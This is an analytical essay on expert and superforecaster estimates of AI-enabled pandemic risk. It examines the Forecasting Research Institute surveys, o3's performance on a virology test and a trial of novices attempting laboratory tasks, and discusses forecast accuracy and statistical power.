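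The Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the superforecasters' results "similar" but gives no separate figures for them. Its chart shows a 95 percent confidence interval around each of the experts' medians. This interval indicates how much the median might have changed if the institute had surveyed different experts, not how far apart the individual answers were.

The institute's later survey about the laboratory trial asked a very similar question about 2028 and better shows how much forecasts varied. Parry and colleagues again report a median of 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter were at or above 1 percent. A risk of 0.005 percent a year implies about one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and 1 percent implies one a century.

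The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and kept them proprietary, so nobody could download them, and if major economies required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI.

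The experts judged these measures as a package, so the 0.4 percent does not show which measure matters most or what would happen if governments adopted only some of them. For instance, the White House policy of November 2026 covers scientists with federal funding, which is much narrower than a legal duty on every manufacturer.

### A milestone reached years early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. SecureBio was already testing models on the same questions, but the forecasters did not know this, TIME reported. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the institute had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. The institute thought AI had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

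TIME's headline said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Experts had raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI passed the test, and AI had passed it. But the experts had imagined AI passing in early 2026, when most of them did not expect it to pass for at least another four years. Someone who imagines such an early pass may conclude that AI in general is advancing much faster than expected, and raise the estimate because of everything else such AI might do. The increase therefore reflects more than the effect of good advice on virology.

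People may also say that a result would alarm them and then react much less when it arrives. The survey about the laboratory trial allows a rough check because it came after o3's result. Active Site first approached the institute about it in August 2025, four months after that result. If forecasters had reacted as the experts predicted, their median for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5 percent. It was 0.3 percent again, even though this question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

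This test is imperfect because the two panels had different members and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about o3. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be much more informative. Until then, the 1.5 percent is best read as experts' prediction in early 2025 of what they would believe, not as an estimate of the risk after April 2025.

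### Predicting the laboratory trial

The trial of 153 novices let forecasters make predictions that could be checked within months. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
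| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All the groups overestimated how well the novices would do, the virologists most of all. This may be because virologists have forgotten how hard the work was when they started, or because they mostly see beginners who have a supervisor to correct them, which the trial's participants did not.

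However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The comparison closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate, with a p-value of 0.065. Parry and colleagues tested differences in averages but reported median forecasts, so their tests do not directly apply to the differences in the table. They also repeatedly drew random samples from their forecasters, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples. This is suggestive, but there is still a fair chance that a new set of forecasters would have produced a different order.

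The ranking also depends on what we ask the forecasters to get right. Dividing the medians, the superforecasters expected AI to make success about twice as likely, while the virologists expected it to be only a third more likely. The observed ratio was 0.79, and a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial put the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32. The virologists badly misjudged how many beginners would succeed, but their forecast of the proportional uplift was closer to both figures than the superforecasters' was. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, since no single forecaster may have held both.)

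*Forecasting Social Science* (Della Vigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 66 research projects with known results and found that forecasters overestimated the effects on average. Their average forecasts still helped to predict which effects would be larger. Forecasts of a single trial cannot show whether biosecurity specialists have this more useful skill, because testing it requires comparing effects across several trials.

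### Could the trial have detected the forecast effect?

Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect an increase from about 19 to 40 percent. That is a larger effect than the forecasters expected. Because they mention the forecasts of 12 and 27 percent just before the required sample size, a reader could easily conclude that 75 was enough to detect the smaller effect.

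If the forecasters had been right, we would expect about nine successes in the internet-only group and 21 in the AI group. A trial of this size would then have had about a 70 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The researchers had planned for a 90 percent chance, which would have required about 130 people in each group.

The forecast for AI users is hard to reconcile with the result. If they really had a 27 percent chance of completing the core tasks, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would do so is about one in a million. The forecast for the internet-only group was much more consistent with the result. With a true success rate of 12 percent, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9 percent of the time.

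The trial is strong evidence that the forecasters overestimated how well beginners with AI would do, but only weak evidence that they overestimated AI's proportional effect. Their medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

### A small change in the estimated risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The actual drop may be even smaller, because Parry and colleagues give the first-round median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3 percent in their main text but 0.2 percent in a footnote.

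A small change is reasonable because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and the trial provided no evidence about accidents in professional laboratories, or about states or trained scientists. Suppose a forecaster had put the risk at 0.3 percent, attributing 0.2 percentage points to those sources and 0.1 points to novices with AI. Even if the trial had convinced this person that AI would never help a novice, the estimate could fall only to 0.2 percent.

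The forecasters also seem to have taken the trial seriously where it was most relevant. They lowered their outbreak forecasts notably less than their forecasts of whether novices could complete the full process of making a virus, as we would expect if they think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

Some of the forecasters' other answers suggest insensitivity. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the internet-only group. The median outbreak estimate in that scenario was 0.7 percent. But before the real results came out, the median forecasts were that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2025 and that the risk was 0.3 percent. Anyone who held both views would be inconsistent, or would at least need to explain why a result close to what they already expected should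 more than double the risk. The medians may come from different people, and the imagined gap between the groups was larger than the expected one, so these answers do not prove that the forecasters were insensitive.

A person who accepted the forecasts for later trials also could not cite rapid AI progress to justify leaving the outbreak estimate unchanged. The trial tested models from mid-2025 and the outbreak question was about 2028, so better models could restore the risk that the trial seemed to remove. But the forecasters did not expect much improvement. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030.

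Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6 and 7.5 percent, so the forecasters agreed with one another, but the result could not be predicted that precisely. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7 percent, the result of a trial this size would fall outside that range by chance more often than not. Outbreak estimates also converged in the second survey. Parry and colleagues took this as a sign of greater consensus, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, and may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

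A fall of a third seems defensible because the trial had few successes and concerned one part of one route to an outbreak. The starting estimate is harder to defend. It was the same as in the survey before o3's result, even though experts had said that such a result would multiply it by five. We should doubt how much evidence went into an estimate that hardly changes after good or bad news.

### Accurate forecasts and rare events

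Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial, using a score that rewards both accuracy and precision across 12 questions with known answers. The group contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median outbreak estimate was 0.18 percent at first and 0.10 percent after they learned the results. Their accuracy in predicting the trial may not carry over to estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

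These estimates are lower than those of the full sample, but the top 15 still disagreed widely about the outbreak, even though they were all good at predicting the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a more than seventyfold difference.

A forecaster can predict a trial well by knowing how often beginners make mistakes and how small experimental effects usually are. Predicting an outbreak also requires estimating how many people want to cause one, whether the authorities will stop them, how the disease would spread and how safely professional laboratories operate. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, and Williams considers it an open question whether their skill extends to longer periods.

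*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, which gives no strong reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

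Superforecasters may tend to predict modest effects and gradual change. That would explain why they did well on the laboratory trial, which had a null result, but underestimated AI progress. One trial with a null result is not enough to tell whether their forecast came from this tendency or from insight into biology.

Waiting for outcomes will not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. They would then give 2028 a 99.7 percent and a 98.5 percent chance of passing without one, so a year without an outbreak would barely favour the lower estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 such years to favour that estimate by 20 to one. A single outbreak would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but it would favour an estimate of 10 percent even more.

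Williams proposed asking forecasters about outcomes common enough to check, such as the share of DNA manufacturers that voluntarily screen customers and orders, or how quickly AI learns to answer biology questions. Forecasters could build a track record on these within a few years. The virology test has already exposed one large error in such a forecast. But forecasters would still have to estimate how many people will try to cause a catastrophe before they could turn that record into a yearly probability of one, and they have almost no past outcomes to learn from when making that estimate.
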